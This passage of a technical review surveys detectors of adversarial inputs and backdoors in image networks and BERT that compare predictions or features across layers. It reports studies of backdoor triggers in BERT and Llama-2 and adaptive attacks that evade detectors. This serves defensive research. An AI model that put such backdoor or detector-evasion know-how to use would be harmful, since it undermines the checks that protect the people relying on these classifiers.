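These shifts usually came late in the network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the largest growth most often came at the last step, from the final features to the class scores. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it came between the last two blocks of layers. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it also came between the last two blocks in the two ResNet networks, but in the two VGG networks it came at the first step, from the pixels to the first block.

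The comparison with harmless changes may exaggerate the contrast. An attack starts with a tiny difference, while cropping or mirroring an image changes many pixels by a lot, so the difference starts large and has less room to grow. A related test suggests that this explains only part of the contrast. When Yun and colleagues combined the largest growth with a measure of output stability and set the threshold using only noisy images, they flagged 79.8% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate on noise. The same threshold also flagged 65.6% of cropped images and 54.3% of mirrored ones.

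An attack could also greatly increase the distance at a layer without changing which class the layer favours, and a small change near the boundary between two classes could be enough to flip the prediction. So the VGG results don't prove that the first block already favoured the wrong class, and the late shifts in the other networks don't prove that every earlier layer favoured the right one.

### The recovery test and the logit-layer test

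A deployed detector has no clean copy of a suspicious image, so it can't measure growth directly. Yun and colleagues use two tests that need only the suspicious image.

The recovery test checks whether the earlier layers fit the last one. For each of a range of earlier layers, Yun and colleagues train a small network to reconstruct that layer's output from the final features, using only clean images. For a new image, they run the classifier, reconstruct the earlier layers and record the squared error eₖ at each. The score is

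RT = (log m − H) · log ē

where m is the number of reconstructed layers and ē is the average error. H is the entropy of the errors after softmax, which is highest when all the errors are equal. The first factor is therefore large when the errors are concentrated in a few layers.

For example, four layers with errors of 2, 2, 2 and 2 have an average of 2 and no concentration, so the score is 0. Errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5 have the same average, but the score is about 1.12 × 0.69 = 0.78.

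The recovery test can't check the class scores themselves, because no later layer exists from which to reconstruct them. Yun and colleagues cover this step with the logit-layer test ("logits" are the raw class scores):

1. They learn between one and six image transformations on clean images, starting from transformations that change nothing. Training favours transformations that alter the intermediate features while leaving the prediction stable.
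2. For a new image, they apply each transformation and measure how much the output changes and how much the intermediate features change.
3. They multiply the output change by the entropy of the original class probabilities, divide by the feature change and take the logarithm. The score is the average over the transformations.

A high score means the classifier was unsure or its prediction changed a lot for a small change in features. To combine the tests, Yun and colleagues convert each score to its rank among clean images, convert that rank to a position on a normal curve, then square the positions and add them. Because of the squaring, unusually low scores also count as signs of manipulation.

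The combined detector had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on CIFAR-10 for every attack with a reported result in the main comparison, and from 0.91 to nearly 1.00 on ImageNet. Yun and colleagues also tested a vision transformer, an image network with the same basic design as BERT. There the AUROC ranged from 0.91 to nearly 1.00 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.85 to nearly 1.00 on CIFAR-100.

The strong results provide less evidence about location than the name of the hypothesis suggests. When Yun and colleagues removed the concentration factor from the recovery test, the average AUROC fell by only about 0.01, while removing the size of the errors reduced it by 0.10. The detector works mainly because the layers of attacked images fit together badly, and it hardly matters whether the misfit is in a few layers or many.

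### Predicting deep features from early ones

Mumcu and Yilmaz work in the opposite direction, using the features of earlier layers to predict those just before the output. Their method, Layer Regression, takes the middle 60% of the output of three selected layers and feeds these values to a small network with two hidden layers. They train this network on clean images to minimize the squared prediction error, and use the error as the alarm score. An attack that leaves the early features nearly intact but changes the deep ones should make the small network's prediction wrong.

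An attack changes the first layer least, but the final features are hard to predict from that layer, even for clean images. They are easy to predict from a layer just below the output, but the attack has probably changed that layer too. Mumcu and Yilmaz used the 5th, 8th and 13th convolutional layers of ResNet-50, and found that detection was worse when they took layers only from the beginning or only from the end.

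Layer Regression's average AUROC was 0.98 across six image networks, two datasets and seven attacks. The best of six other fast methods averaged 0.64, though most of those were designed to remove attacks rather than detect them. Layer Regression took 0.0004 seconds per image. EPS-AD, a detector that uses an image-generating model, was about as accurate in a smaller test but took 3 seconds. Layer Regression was therefore about 7,500 times faster, not 1.3 million times as Mumcu and Yilmaz state.

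The method also worked on video, with an average AUROC of 0.93, and on one attack against speech recognition, with an AUROC of 0.99. In both cases the attacker makes small adjustments to continuous values, as with images. Mumcu and Yilmaz did not test the method on text, where the assumption that an attack changes the input only slightly fails.

### Middle layers that keep the right class

The evidence closest to layer classifiers comes from *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They compared each layer's output with the average output for each class and took the most similar class as that layer's prediction. This gives each layer a simple classifier without further training.

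Sun and colleagues tested two networks on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 with nine blocks and a ResNet-18 with eight. On clean images, the features became more similar to the correct class from block to block. On attacked images, this similarity fell in the later blocks as the features moved towards the wrong class. In the ResNet-20, blocks 2, 3 and 4 each classified more than 35% of attacked images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

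They used this in two ways. To detect attacks, they added up each class's similarity across all but the final layers and flagged the image if no class scored above a threshold. This flagged 80.3% of attacked images on the ResNet-20, and detection accuracy on the ResNet-18 was 82.8%. To recover the right class, they took a vote among blocks 2, 3 and 4 on each flagged image. Accuracy on attacked images rose from about 5% to 44.2% on the ResNet-20 and 46.1% on the ResNet-18.

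The original class is therefore often still present in the first half of the network, but the vote doesn't recover it for more than half of the attacked images. The method also reduced accuracy on clean images by 9.3 and 12.2 percentage points. Only flagged images get a new label, so the detector must have flagged at least that share of clean images. Sun and colleagues used attacked images to set the threshold and choose the three blocks, although they describe the method as needing no prior information about attacks.

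A late change may also be typical of errors in general. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* compared an ordinary vision transformer with copies trained on blurred or noisy images. On such images, all the models gave the correct class about the same probability in the early layers. The copies trained on the strongest blur or noise gave it a higher probability than the others only in the middle to late layers. These images weren't attacks, so a late loss of the correct class isn't by itself evidence of one.

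*Inference Time Evidences of Adversarial Attacks for Forensic on Transformers* (Lemarchant, Li and colleagues, 2023) studied two families of vision transformers under three attacks. It measured how far across the image each attention head attended and how similar the layers' outputs were to one another. Both of these internal measures separated attacked from clean images less well than the frequencies in the image or the uncertainty of the final prediction.

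This is compatible with the high scores of Layer Regression, which had an AUROC of at least 0.97 on the same type of network on ImageNet. Lemarchant and colleagues added up the differences over all heads or all pairs of layers, which can hide a change in one place. Their similarity measure also needs several images at once, so it can't judge a single input. However, they found the strongest reactions to attacks at the boundaries between groups of similar layers.

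### Conflicting results on BERT

Sapenov and Sapenov (2026), in *The Adversarial Conditioning Paradox*, looked for traces of attacks in each BERT layer's sensitivity to small changes. A layer may amplify changes in some directions much more than in others. The condition number is the amplification in a strongly amplified direction divided by the amplification in a weakly amplified one, so a high value means the layer's sensitivity is very uneven.

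According to their presentation slides, this number separated attacked from clean film reviews only near the end of the network. At layer 12 of a fine-tuned BERT, it averaged 38.5 for TextFooler's texts and 20.2 for clean ones. The AUROC there was 0.91 for TextFooler, 0.86 for PWWS and 0.85 for DeepWordBug, which changes characters. At layers 1 to 9, the AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58. In a BERT without fine-tuning, layer 12 separated them no better than the lower layers, which suggests that fine-tuning creates the signal.

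The official abstract of *The Adversarial Conditioning Paradox* reports the opposite result, that attacked texts have lower condition numbers than clean ones and that the difference appears in early layers. The AUROC is 0.72 for TextFooler, 0.75 for DeepWordBug and 0.59 for PWWS, though the last is not statistically significant. According to the abstract, the distance between text vectors "fails completely", with an AUROC of about 0.25. But reversing the direction of the alarm would raise that to about 0.75, which matches the best result in the abstract.

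The slides and the abstract can't both describe the same effect, so neither is good evidence of where an attack changes the prediction until someone reproduces its result. Even if the slides are right, a high condition number at layer 12 shows where the network is sensitive, which may not be where the predicted class changed. TextFooler's texts probably lie close to the boundary between classes, as do ambiguous clean texts, and the last layer may be especially sensitive there.

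### The vulnerable attention heads in toxicity classifiers

Furniturewala and Zubiaga looked for the attention heads that an attack works through. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa to recognize toxic text, then attacked them with a method that uses the network's weights to choose replacement words. Accuracy on the attacked texts was close to zero. They then set the output of one head at a time to zero and measured how many attacked texts the classifier got right again.

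The most important attention head was in layer 9 in BERT and layer 6 in RoBERTa, and in each model it was the same head on both datasets. On Jigsaw, a set of Wikipedia comments written by people, removing it restored 50.5 percentage points of accuracy in BERT and 70.4 in RoBERTa. On ToxiGen, a set of machine-generated statements about minority groups, removing it restored about 24 points in each model. In Llama Guard 2, a generative safety model with 32 layers and 1,024 heads, removing one head restored 37.3 points on ToxiGen.

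If the attack only took effect at these heads, perfect layer classifiers would show eight mismatches in BERT and five in RoBERTa, with one switch in each. Realistic classifiers would average about 5.9 mismatches for BERT, where the change comes at layer 9, and 3.8 for RoBERTa, where it comes at layer 6, compared with 2.3 on clean text. Attacks on RoBERTa would therefore be harder to detect, and even harder because its first few layers are particularly poor at predicting the class.

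However, the Jigsaw results have a simpler explanation. Only 583 of the comments that Furniturewala and Zubiaga attacked were toxic. The attack succeeded on 5,026 comments in BERT and 2,415 in RoBERTa, so at least 88% and 76% of these, respectively, were harmless comments that the classifier now called toxic. A classifier that always answered "non-toxic" would get all of these harmless comments right. Furniturewala and Zubiaga found that the vulnerable heads detect toxic text, so removing them pushes the classifier towards answering "non-toxic". This push could account for most of the restored accuracy, whatever the depth at which the attack took effect.

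The results on clean Jigsaw comments support this. In both networks, the head that mattered most for the attack also mattered most for ordinary classification. Removing it reduced accuracy on a balanced set of clean comments by 5.0 points in BERT and 11.6 in RoBERTa, far more than the abstract's maximum of 0.6. On ToxiGen, mostly different heads mattered for clean and attacked text, so the result is more specific to attacks. But about half of the ToxiGen texts were toxic, and a general push towards one answer could still restore 24 points.

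Removing a head also doesn't show what the layers below it would have predicted. The wrong evidence may already be present at the replaced word in layer 1, and the head in layer 9 may only carry it to the classification token. Several earlier heads may also have already carried some of it to that token. Running layer classifiers on the same attacked comments would show directly at which layer the prediction changes.

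### What label counts and feature scores need

The detectors that compare features keep information that a predicted label discards, so they can flag a layer's output as unusual even when its most likely class hasn't changed. Their requirements differ by method.

| Method | Attacked inputs | Clean inputs | Extra computation per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch and switch counts | None | With labels, to train the layer classifiers | Almost none |
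| AdvNet | A few hundred or more per task | With labels | About 22 more runs of the network |
| Recovery and logit-layer tests | None | Without labels | Reconstruction networks and one more run per transformation |
| Layer Regression | None | Without labels | One small network |
| Feature paths of Sun and colleagues | To set the threshold and choose layers | With labels, to calculate class averages | Comparisons with every class at each layer |

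Every method also needs clean inputs to set or check the alarm threshold. In the main comparison of overhead, the recovery and logit-layer tests add about 1.5 times as many weights as there are in the small ResNet-110 they monitor. The largest version Yun and colleagues tried adds about three times as many weights as the ResNet has, but in one test a version that adds 0.24 times as many had an AUROC just 0.003 lower.

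Reconstruction error requires no labels, which can help when a network is already in service, because an operator can collect ordinary inputs without asking anyone to classify them. Label counts are easier to interpret. If nine layer classifiers all predict "toxic" and raise an alarm, a moderator knows which other answer to consider, whereas from a large reconstruction error the moderator learns only that something is unusual.

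Yun and colleagues set the threshold with a rule that would work equally well for mismatch counts. To keep false alarms at or below a rate α, they sort the scores of n clean inputs from smallest to largest and use the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Only scores above this threshold raise an alarm. With 1,000 clean inputs and α = 5%, the threshold is the 951st smallest score. This limit on false alarms holds on average over possible samples, and only if future clean inputs resemble those in the sample. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, heavily pixelated but otherwise clean images raised an alarm 78.8% of the time. Setting a new threshold on pixelated images reduced this to 4.9%.

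Neither Yun and colleagues nor Mumcu and Yilmaz tested their detectors on text, so it isn't known whether comparing features between layers would beat the counts on BERT. Yoo and colleagues' detector suggests that BERT's features contain much more evidence of an attack than the predicted labels do, but it uses only the last layer.

Both image detectors are also much less effective against an attacker who knows how they work. Layer Regression's AUROC fell to about 0.80. Against the combined recovery and logit-layer tests, an attack designed to fool the classifier and lower the alarm score at the same time succeeded on 77% to 79% of images, at a false positive rate of 5%. It did so even though these two aims conflicted. In 99.8% of the attacked images that Yun and colleagues examined, the pixel changes that most increased the classifier's error pointed away from those that most reduced the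 recovery score. An attacker on BERT could try the same approach by choosing words that mislead the early layers as well as the last one, which would bring the mismatch count down towards its normal level.

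## Other reasons why layers disagree, and false alarms

Layer classifiers also disagree with the final label on many clean inputs, especially ambiguous ones and ones the network gets wrong. If an operator treats every disagreement as an attack, these inputs will cause false alarms. Most services see few attacks, so the false alarms can easily outnumber the correct ones.

### Overthinking

Kaya and colleagues say that a network overthinks an input when a layer classifier already predicts the correct class before the last layer. Usually the final label is correct too, so the only cost is wasted computation. Sometimes the later layers replace the correct class with a wrong one, which Kaya and colleagues call the destructive effect of overthinking. In symbols, with y for the correct class, ŷᵢ for a layer classifier's prediction and ŷₙ for the final label, the effect occurs when

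ŷᵢ = y ≠ ŷₙ

for at least one i. An attack that takes effect late in the network produces the same pattern.

The main example is VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, with six layer classifiers on the frozen network. None of the images in this or the other tests had been manipulated. VGG-16 misclassified 41% of the test images. For 16% of all images, or about two fifths of the errors, at least one layer classifier had predicted the correct class. Across the networks tested, this happened on an average of 4% of images in CIFAR-10, 13% in CIFAR-100 and 14% in Tiny ImageNet. Given the networks' average accuracies, that is roughly half of the errors on CIFAR-10, 43% on CIFAR-100 and a third on Tiny ImageNet.

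Luck could explain part of the CIFAR-10 figure, because one correct prediction out of six is enough to count. Six independent random guesses among ten classes would include the correct class 47% of the time. With the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, that falls to 3%, so luck can't explain much of the effect there.

Kaya and colleagues looked at 46 images that only the first layer classifier got right. They suggest that it recognized the most prominent object, while later layers picked up misleading details. In one image of a partly peeled banana, the first classifier responded to the fruit's overall shape, but the last one responded to the exposed top and predicted ice cream.

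### The confusion score

To turn such disagreements into a warning of likely errors, Kaya and colleagues measure how far each layer classifier's probabilities are from the final ones. They add up the absolute differences over all classes, then over all layer classifiers:

C = Σᵢ Σ_c |pₙ(c) − pᵢ(c)|

Here pᵢ(c) is the probability that layer classifier i gives to class c, and pₙ(c) is the final probability. Each layer classifier contributes between 0 (identical probabilities) and 2 (complete disagreement). The score is C minus its average over the training images, divided by its standard deviation over those images, so a score of 1 means one standard deviation more confusion than the training average.

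This invented example has three classes and three layer classifiers.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Distance from the final probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer classifier 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.0 |
| Layer classifier 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8 |
| Layer classifier 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.0 = 0.2 |
| Final | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | – |

The distances add up to 2.0. If this sum averages 1.2 over the training images, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the confusion score is (2.0 − 1.2) / 0.5 = 1.6. The mismatch count for this input is 2. Like D′, the confusion score can be high even when the mismatch count is 0.

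For VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, the confusion score averaged −0.29 when the final label was correct and 0.71 when it was wrong. Final-layer confidence, the probability of the predicted class, averaged 0.93 for correct labels and 0.71 for wrong ones. Of the 4,135 errors, 5.5% had a lower confusion score than the average correct prediction, while 24% had higher confidence. Disagreement between layers may therefore reveal some errors that confidence misses. However, the two averages may flag different shares of the correct predictions when used as cut-offs, and a fair comparison would hold that share fixed.

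### Inputs that settle late

Some inputs are harder to classify than others for reasons unrelated to tampering. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) measures this difficulty by how late in the network the prediction settles. Each layer's prediction is the most common class among the 30 training images whose outputs at that layer are closest to the new image's. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which every prediction matches the final one. If the layers predict 00001111111 in order and the final label is 1, the prediction depth is layer 5.

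The experiments used convolutional networks and a simpler fully connected one on four sets of small images. Images whose predictions settled in later layers were more often misclassified, and networks trained on different random subsets of the data agreed less about them. These images also lay closer to the boundary between classes. In VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10, prediction depth had a correlation of −0.70 with the gap between the two highest class scores and −0.69 with the estimated size of the smallest change that would flip the label. An image whose prediction settles late is therefore likely to be easier to attack, but its layers are also more likely to disagree when there is no attack.

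Baldock and colleagues also changed the training so that it no longer encouraged large gaps between class scores. The average gap shrank from 16 to 0.0002, and the network separated its training images by class only in the last layers. This single experiment suggests that small gaps and late predictions are closely linked, though the change in training may have had other effects.

Some misclassified images look like members of another class at every layer, so a mismatch count would miss the error. A bird in flight against a blue sky may look like an aeroplane in this way. Other images start out with their correct class at moderate confidence, then lose it in the later layers. Baldock and colleagues selected 100 images that came closest to a related type, which is hard to predict when new to the network but easy to fit when included in the training data with its labels. The complete network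 classified 25% of them correctly, while a middle layer classified 98% correctly. An operator can't pick out such images in advance, because the selection depends on how easily the network fits them when it trains on their labels. A detector that uses only the layer predictions would have trouble telling them from attacks.

All of this evidence comes from images. Baldock and colleagues expect the results to carry over to other tasks but didn't test them. If they do hold for text, the false positive rate in the main BERT study is too low, because Biju and colleagues used only clean texts that BERT had classified correctly. Among those texts, 23.1% had more than two mismatches. Suppose BERT gets 8% of clean texts wrong, and these errors have more than two mismatches as often as attacked texts do, 52.5% of the time. The false positive rate then becomes

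0.92 × 23.1% + 0.08 × 52.5% = 25.5%

The difference is modest for an accurate classifier but would be larger on tasks that BERT finds difficult.

### Backdoors

A backdoor, which an attacker plants during training, can also make the layers disagree. Kaya and colleagues tested a VGG-16 network that classified ordinary CIFAR-10 images with 92% accuracy but labelled nearly any image "dog" if it had a small white square in the bottom right corner. On images with the square, they measured the accuracy of the later layer classifiers:

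| Classifier | Accuracy on images with the trigger |
|---|---|
| Fourth of six | 87% |
| Fifth | 76% |
| Sixth | 38% |
| Final | 12% |

The fourth classifier must disagree with the final label on at least 75% of these images, because the two accuracies differ by that much. A mismatch count would probably have detected this backdoor well, though Kaya and colleagues didn't test one. They used early exit instead, accepting the first prediction with a probability above 0.8. In this test of one network and one trigger, accuracy on the triggered images rose from 12% to 84%, and the share labelled "dog" fell from 98% to 17%. About a tenth of CIFAR-10 images are dogs, so some of the remaining "dog" labels are presumably correct.

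*Can We Mitigate Backdoor Attack Using Adversarial Detection Methods?* (2020) trains a nearest-neighbour classifier on each layer and estimates how likely the predicted label is to switch between neighbouring layers. The method was originally meant for attacked inputs and closely resembles the switch count. *TED++* (2025) builds on an earlier detector, TED, which tracks where an input lies relative to each class at each layer. Triggered inputs start near their own class and move towards the attacker's class in deeper layers. *TED-LaST* (2025) found that this tracking works less well with subtle triggers, because some triggered inputs look much like clean members of the attacker's class at most layers.

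In *Expose Backdoors on the Way*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022) measured how detectable six text backdoor attacks were at every layer of BERT. They calculated the distance from the classification token's vector to the nearest class of clean film reviews, adjusting for how much clean vectors normally vary in each direction. The table gives the AUROC of this distance at four of the twelve layers.

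| Attack | Layer 1 | Layer 5 | Layer 7 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word as trigger | 0.54 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sentence as trigger | 0.50 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| RIPPLES (designed to survive fine-tuning) | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| Layer-wise poisoning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Change to the trigger word's vector | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| The same, without the task's data | 0.54 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.79 |

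Layer 7 separated triggered from clean reviews almost perfectly for every attack, while the last layer was often much worse. At the last layer, many triggered reviews look like ordinary positive ones, as the attacker intends. Chen and colleagues didn't know in advance which layer would work best against a new attack, so their detector puts each layer's distances on a common scale and uses the largest one. It missed an average of 0.5% of triggered texts on short film reviews and 3.1% on long ones, but it missed 30% for one attack on a set of tweets.

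Counting label mismatches might not work as well as measuring these distances. Layer-wise poisoning, for example, also trains the backdoor into the earlier layers, so the layer classifiers might predict the attacker's class from the start and produce few mismatches. A distance score would still detect the unusual vectors.

The change can also come early in generative models. *CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2024) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers in Llama-2-7B. In backdoored versions, the trigger disturbed the usually smooth change between layers in the early to middle part of the model. The same trigger caused little disturbance in an unmodified version. *CROW* used this finding to remove backdoors by further training, not to flag individual inputs.

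### Low confidence as a simpler explanation

Attacks that stop as soon as the label changes, such as TextFooler, tend to leave texts close to the boundary between two classes, where the classifier on an earlier layer could easily predict the other class. Layers might therefore disagree on attacked texts only because of this closeness, which many ambiguous clean texts share. If so, the final probabilities, which the network already computes, should work just as well for detecting these attacks.

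*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) uses the probability of the predicted class to detect ordinary errors and inputs unlike the training data. This probability is misleading as a direct measure of confidence, but it can still be useful for ranking inputs. A low probability doesn't distinguish an attack from an ordinary error or an unfamiliar input.

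In *ADDMU*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) compared this threshold with dedicated text detectors on BERT. They ran four attacks on four datasets, both in the usual form and in a "far-boundary" form that kept changing the text until the wrong class had a probability of at least 0.9 (0.7 on SNLI). The next table averages the detection rates over the 16 combinations of attack and dataset, with 10% of clean texts wrongly flagged.

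| Detector | Usual attacks | Far-boundary attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Final-layer confidence | 66.4% | 46.8% |
| Last-layer detector of Yoo and colleagues | 63.6% | 45.2% |
| How unlikely GPT-2 finds the text | 41.3% | 44.0% |
| ADDMU | 73.5% | 65.8% |

The confidence threshold did slightly better than the last-layer detector, which models the vectors of the clean training texts. Both caught about 30% fewer attacks when the attacks went further. The attacks that the last-layer detector caught tended to have a small gap between the two highest class probabilities, while those it missed had a larger one.

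Yin and colleagues conclude that existing detectors do worse than random guessing on far-boundary attacks, but their figures don't support this. They base the claim on F1 scores below 50%, whereas a detector that flagged 10% of texts at random would have an F1 score of about 17%. On short film reviews, the last-layer detector still had an AUROC of 0.815 against the far-boundary version of TextFooler.

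The last-layer detector's AUROC generally fell only modestly when TextFooler went further, as it had in the earlier test by Yoo and colleagues. The detection rate at a fixed number of false alarms can fall much more. On restaurant reviews, it fell from 72.0% to 31.5%, while AUROC fell from 0.896 to 0.827. The detection rate matters more to an operator who can tolerate few false alarms.

Yin and colleagues' own detector, ADDMU, checks whether a confident prediction is stable. It runs the network on the text ten times, with randomly chosen parts switched off, and measures how much the probabilities vary. It then runs the network on up to 100 copies of the text with randomly masked words and measures how much the original label's probability falls. Its better results on far-boundary attacks suggest that attacked texts can be unstable even when the network is confident, which gives some support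 to the idea behind AdvNet. ADDMU needs about 110 runs of the network for a single-text task.

The confidence threshold also appears to do better than the mismatch count. Its average detection rate corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 78.2% on the usual attacks and 68.4% on the far-boundary ones, compared with 64.7% for flagging any text with more than two mismatches. The comparison is rough because Biju and colleagues used more datasets and attacks and counted mismatches in the mutated subnetwork. Yin and colleagues cite AdvNet but didn't test it. Neither study tested whether mismatch counts improve detection beyond what final-layer confidence achieves alone, which would need to be shown to justify using them.

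Comparing attacked and clean texts with the same final-layer confidence could test whether closeness to the decision boundary explains the mismatches. If the attacked texts still had more mismatches, closeness couldn't be the whole explanation. Attacks that push a text further into the wrong class would be another test, though the result is hard to predict. They might also change the earlier classifiers' predictions, which would reduce mismatches, or they might change mainly the last layers, so that the earlier classifiers still disagreed with a now confident final label.

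Results on images show that low confidence can't explain every detection. *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection* (2019) found that confidence was the best of three detectors against DeepFool, an attack whose images had an average confidence of only 54%. Against BIM, another attack, confidence had an AUROC of 0.144, so the network was usually more confident about attacked images than about clean ones. The paper's own detector reached 0.976. *SafetyNet* (2017) reports a trade-off for the attacker, since images with a confidently wrong label had more abnormal activations, which made them easier to detect. A detector that combined confidence with internal evidence could use this trade-off, if it also exists for text.

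Some missed detections may not be failures, because an attack can change a review's true sentiment. Yin and colleagues asked people to relabel attacked reviews. For one attack on short film reviews, the change reversed the true sentiment in 60% of the texts that ADDMU missed, compared with 14% of those it caught. In one missed text, "bright" had become "bad". If a review has really become negative, every layer should label it negative, and a low mismatch count is correct.

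### How many alarms are real

Take again a service that receives 10,000 texts a day, 1% of them attacks. Flagging every text with more than two mismatches, at the rates from the BERT study, gives

- 100 × 52.5% ≈ 53 real alarms
- 9,900 × 23.1% ≈ 2,287 false alarms

Only about 2.2% of the alarms are real. In general, if a share b of inputs are attacks, t is the true positive rate and f is the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

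bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

The next table compares the mismatch rule with the confidence threshold, using the average detection rate of 66.4% at a 10% false positive rate.

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Real alarms, mismatch rule | Real alarms, confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20.2% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 2.2% | 6.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.7% |

An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by t / f, where t is the share of attacks flagged and f is the share of clean texts flagged. For the mismatch rule that ratio is only 2.3, so odds of 1 to 99 become about 1 to 44. For half the alarms to be real at a base rate of 1%, t would have to be 99 times f. To meet that requirement, a detector that caught 52.5% of attacks could flag no more than about 0.5% of clean texts.

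Flagging an input only when it shows both a mismatch between layers and low confidence would help if the two signals were independent. Their likelihood ratios would then multiply to about 15, and 13% of flagged inputs would be attacks, though the rule would catch only 35% of attacks. But if mismatches mostly reflect closeness to the decision boundary, the second signal adds little information.

The mismatch rule looks more useful if the operator also wants to find ordinary errors. If, as assumed earlier, BERT gets 8% of clean texts wrong and these errors behave like attacks, about 18% of the flagged texts would have a wrong label, compared with 9% of all texts. Only about 2% of the flagged texts would be attacks.

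### Setting the threshold

An operator can reduce false alarms by using clean texts to choose the threshold. The operator first decides what share of clean texts the service has the capacity to recheck, then sets the threshold to the lowest mismatch count that flags no more than that share of a clean sample. Yoo and colleagues use 10% but note that the right figure depends on how much is at stake.

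Suppose the limit is 5% and the operator has 1,000 clean texts with these invented results:

| Mismatches | Clean texts flagged |
|---|---|
| 3 or more | 231 |
| 5 or more | 118 |
| 7 or more | 64 |
| 8 or more | 43 |

The threshold is eight mismatches, which flags 4.3% of clean texts. The operator can't flag exactly 5% by changing the threshold, because the count is a whole number, but could get closer by using final-layer confidence to choose which texts with seven mismatches to flag. A higher threshold also misses more attacks, and the BERT study doesn't report how many. Even if this threshold still caught 52.5% of attacks, only 11% of its alarms would be real when 1% of texts are attacks.

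The false positive rate on new texts will differ somewhat from the rate in the sample. If the true rate is 5%, chance alone gives a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 clean texts and 2.2 with 100. Chen and colleagues set their backdoor detector to flag 5% of clean validation texts. It flagged 6.0% of new film reviews from the same dataset on average, and 7.7% of tweets in one test.

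Recent traffic, which includes ordinary errors and odd texts, can serve as the sample for setting the threshold if attacks are rare. Any attacks in the sample will tend to raise the threshold. If 1% of texts are attacks, a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten, which matters little for a 5% limit on false alarms but a lot for a 0.5% limit.

Checking only texts that receive the label an attacker is likely to want would save further work. Chen and colleagues do this in their backdoor tests. A spammer, for example, wants the label "not spam", so a spam filter can ignore disagreement on messages it will block anyway. If every attack aims for one label and half of the clean texts receive it, this check halves the number of false alarms without detecting fewer attacks. For the mismatch rule at a base rate of 1%, the share of alarms that are real would rise from 2.2% to 4.4%.

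## Early exit and correction by agreement between layers

An operator who can't recheck every suspicious text could use the layer classifiers to choose the answer instead of raising an alarm. If an attack changes the prediction only in the last few layers, a network that stops before them still gives the original answer. Engineers developed early exit to save computation, but it might also protect against such attacks.

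### The patience rule

DeeBERT and similar models stop when a single layer classifier is confident enough. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *BERT Loses Patience*, instead stop when several layer classifiers in a row predict the same class. They keep a counter c, which follows this rule at each layer l:

cₗ = cₗ₋₁ + 1 if ŷₗ = ŷₗ₋₁, and cₗ = 0 otherwise

The first classifier has no predecessor, so c₁ = 0. The network stops at the first layer where the counter reaches a chosen number t, called the patience, and returns that layer's prediction. If the counter never reaches t, the network returns the last classifier's prediction. A patience of t requires t + 1 identical labels in a row, so no text can exit before layer t + 1.

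Here is a short run with two classes:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted class | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Counter | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

With a patience of 3, the network stops at layer 7 and predicts 0. With a patience of 1, it would have stopped at layer 3 and predicted 1. The layers above the exit have no effect on the prediction.

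Zhou and colleagues train the network jointly with the layer classifiers and weight each classifier's loss by its depth, so the twelfth layer counts twelve times as much as the first. They mainly tested ALBERT-base, a 12-layer relative of BERT that uses the same weights at every layer. With a patience of 6, it ran 1.57 times faster and its average score on eight language tasks rose from 84.4 to 85.1. BERT-Base ran 1.62 times faster, but its accuracy fell from 84.5% to 83.6% on MNLI and from 92.1% to 92.0% on film reviews.

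Later systems use other exit rules. According to *A Survey of Early Exit Deep Neural Networks in NLP*, some train a small module to decide when to stop, some stop when neighbouring layers produce similar vectors, and some combine the predictions of all the classifiers.

### When patience should improve accuracy

Zhou and colleagues derive a condition under which patience makes a two-class model more accurate. They assume that all n layer classifiers have the same error rate q, and that the last classifier has error rate p with or without early exit. Patience then improves accuracy if

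n − t < (1 / 2q)ᵗ · (p / q) − p

Take n = 12, q = 0.2 and p = 0.1, so that 1 / 2q = 2.5:

- For t = 4, the left side is 8 and the right side is 2.5⁴ × 0.5 − 0.1 ≈ 19.4, so the condition holds.
- For t = 3, the left side is 9 and the right side is 2.5³ × 0.5 − 0.1 ≈ 7.7, so the condition fails.

A patience of 3 may do no harm even though the condition fails at t = 3. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the proof assumes that texts exit early only as often as they would if every classifier flipped a coin. With an error rate of 20%, the first four classifiers are all correct on 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of texts, so at least that many exit early. By a similar calculation, at most 1.2% of texts exit early with a wrong label. The error rate among early exits is therefore at most about 3%, well below the complete network's 10%.

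These calculations multiply the classifiers' error rates, which is valid only if their errors are independent. Under independence, the first five classifiers are all wrong on 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.03% of texts. But different layers tend to be wrong on the same texts. In the extreme case, all the layer classifiers are wrong on the same 20% of texts. Every text then exits at layer t + 1, and 20% of the answers are wrong, twice the complete network's error rate. Greater patience doesn't help, because the labels never change from one layer to the next. The inequality still holds at t = 4, but early exit makes accuracy worse.

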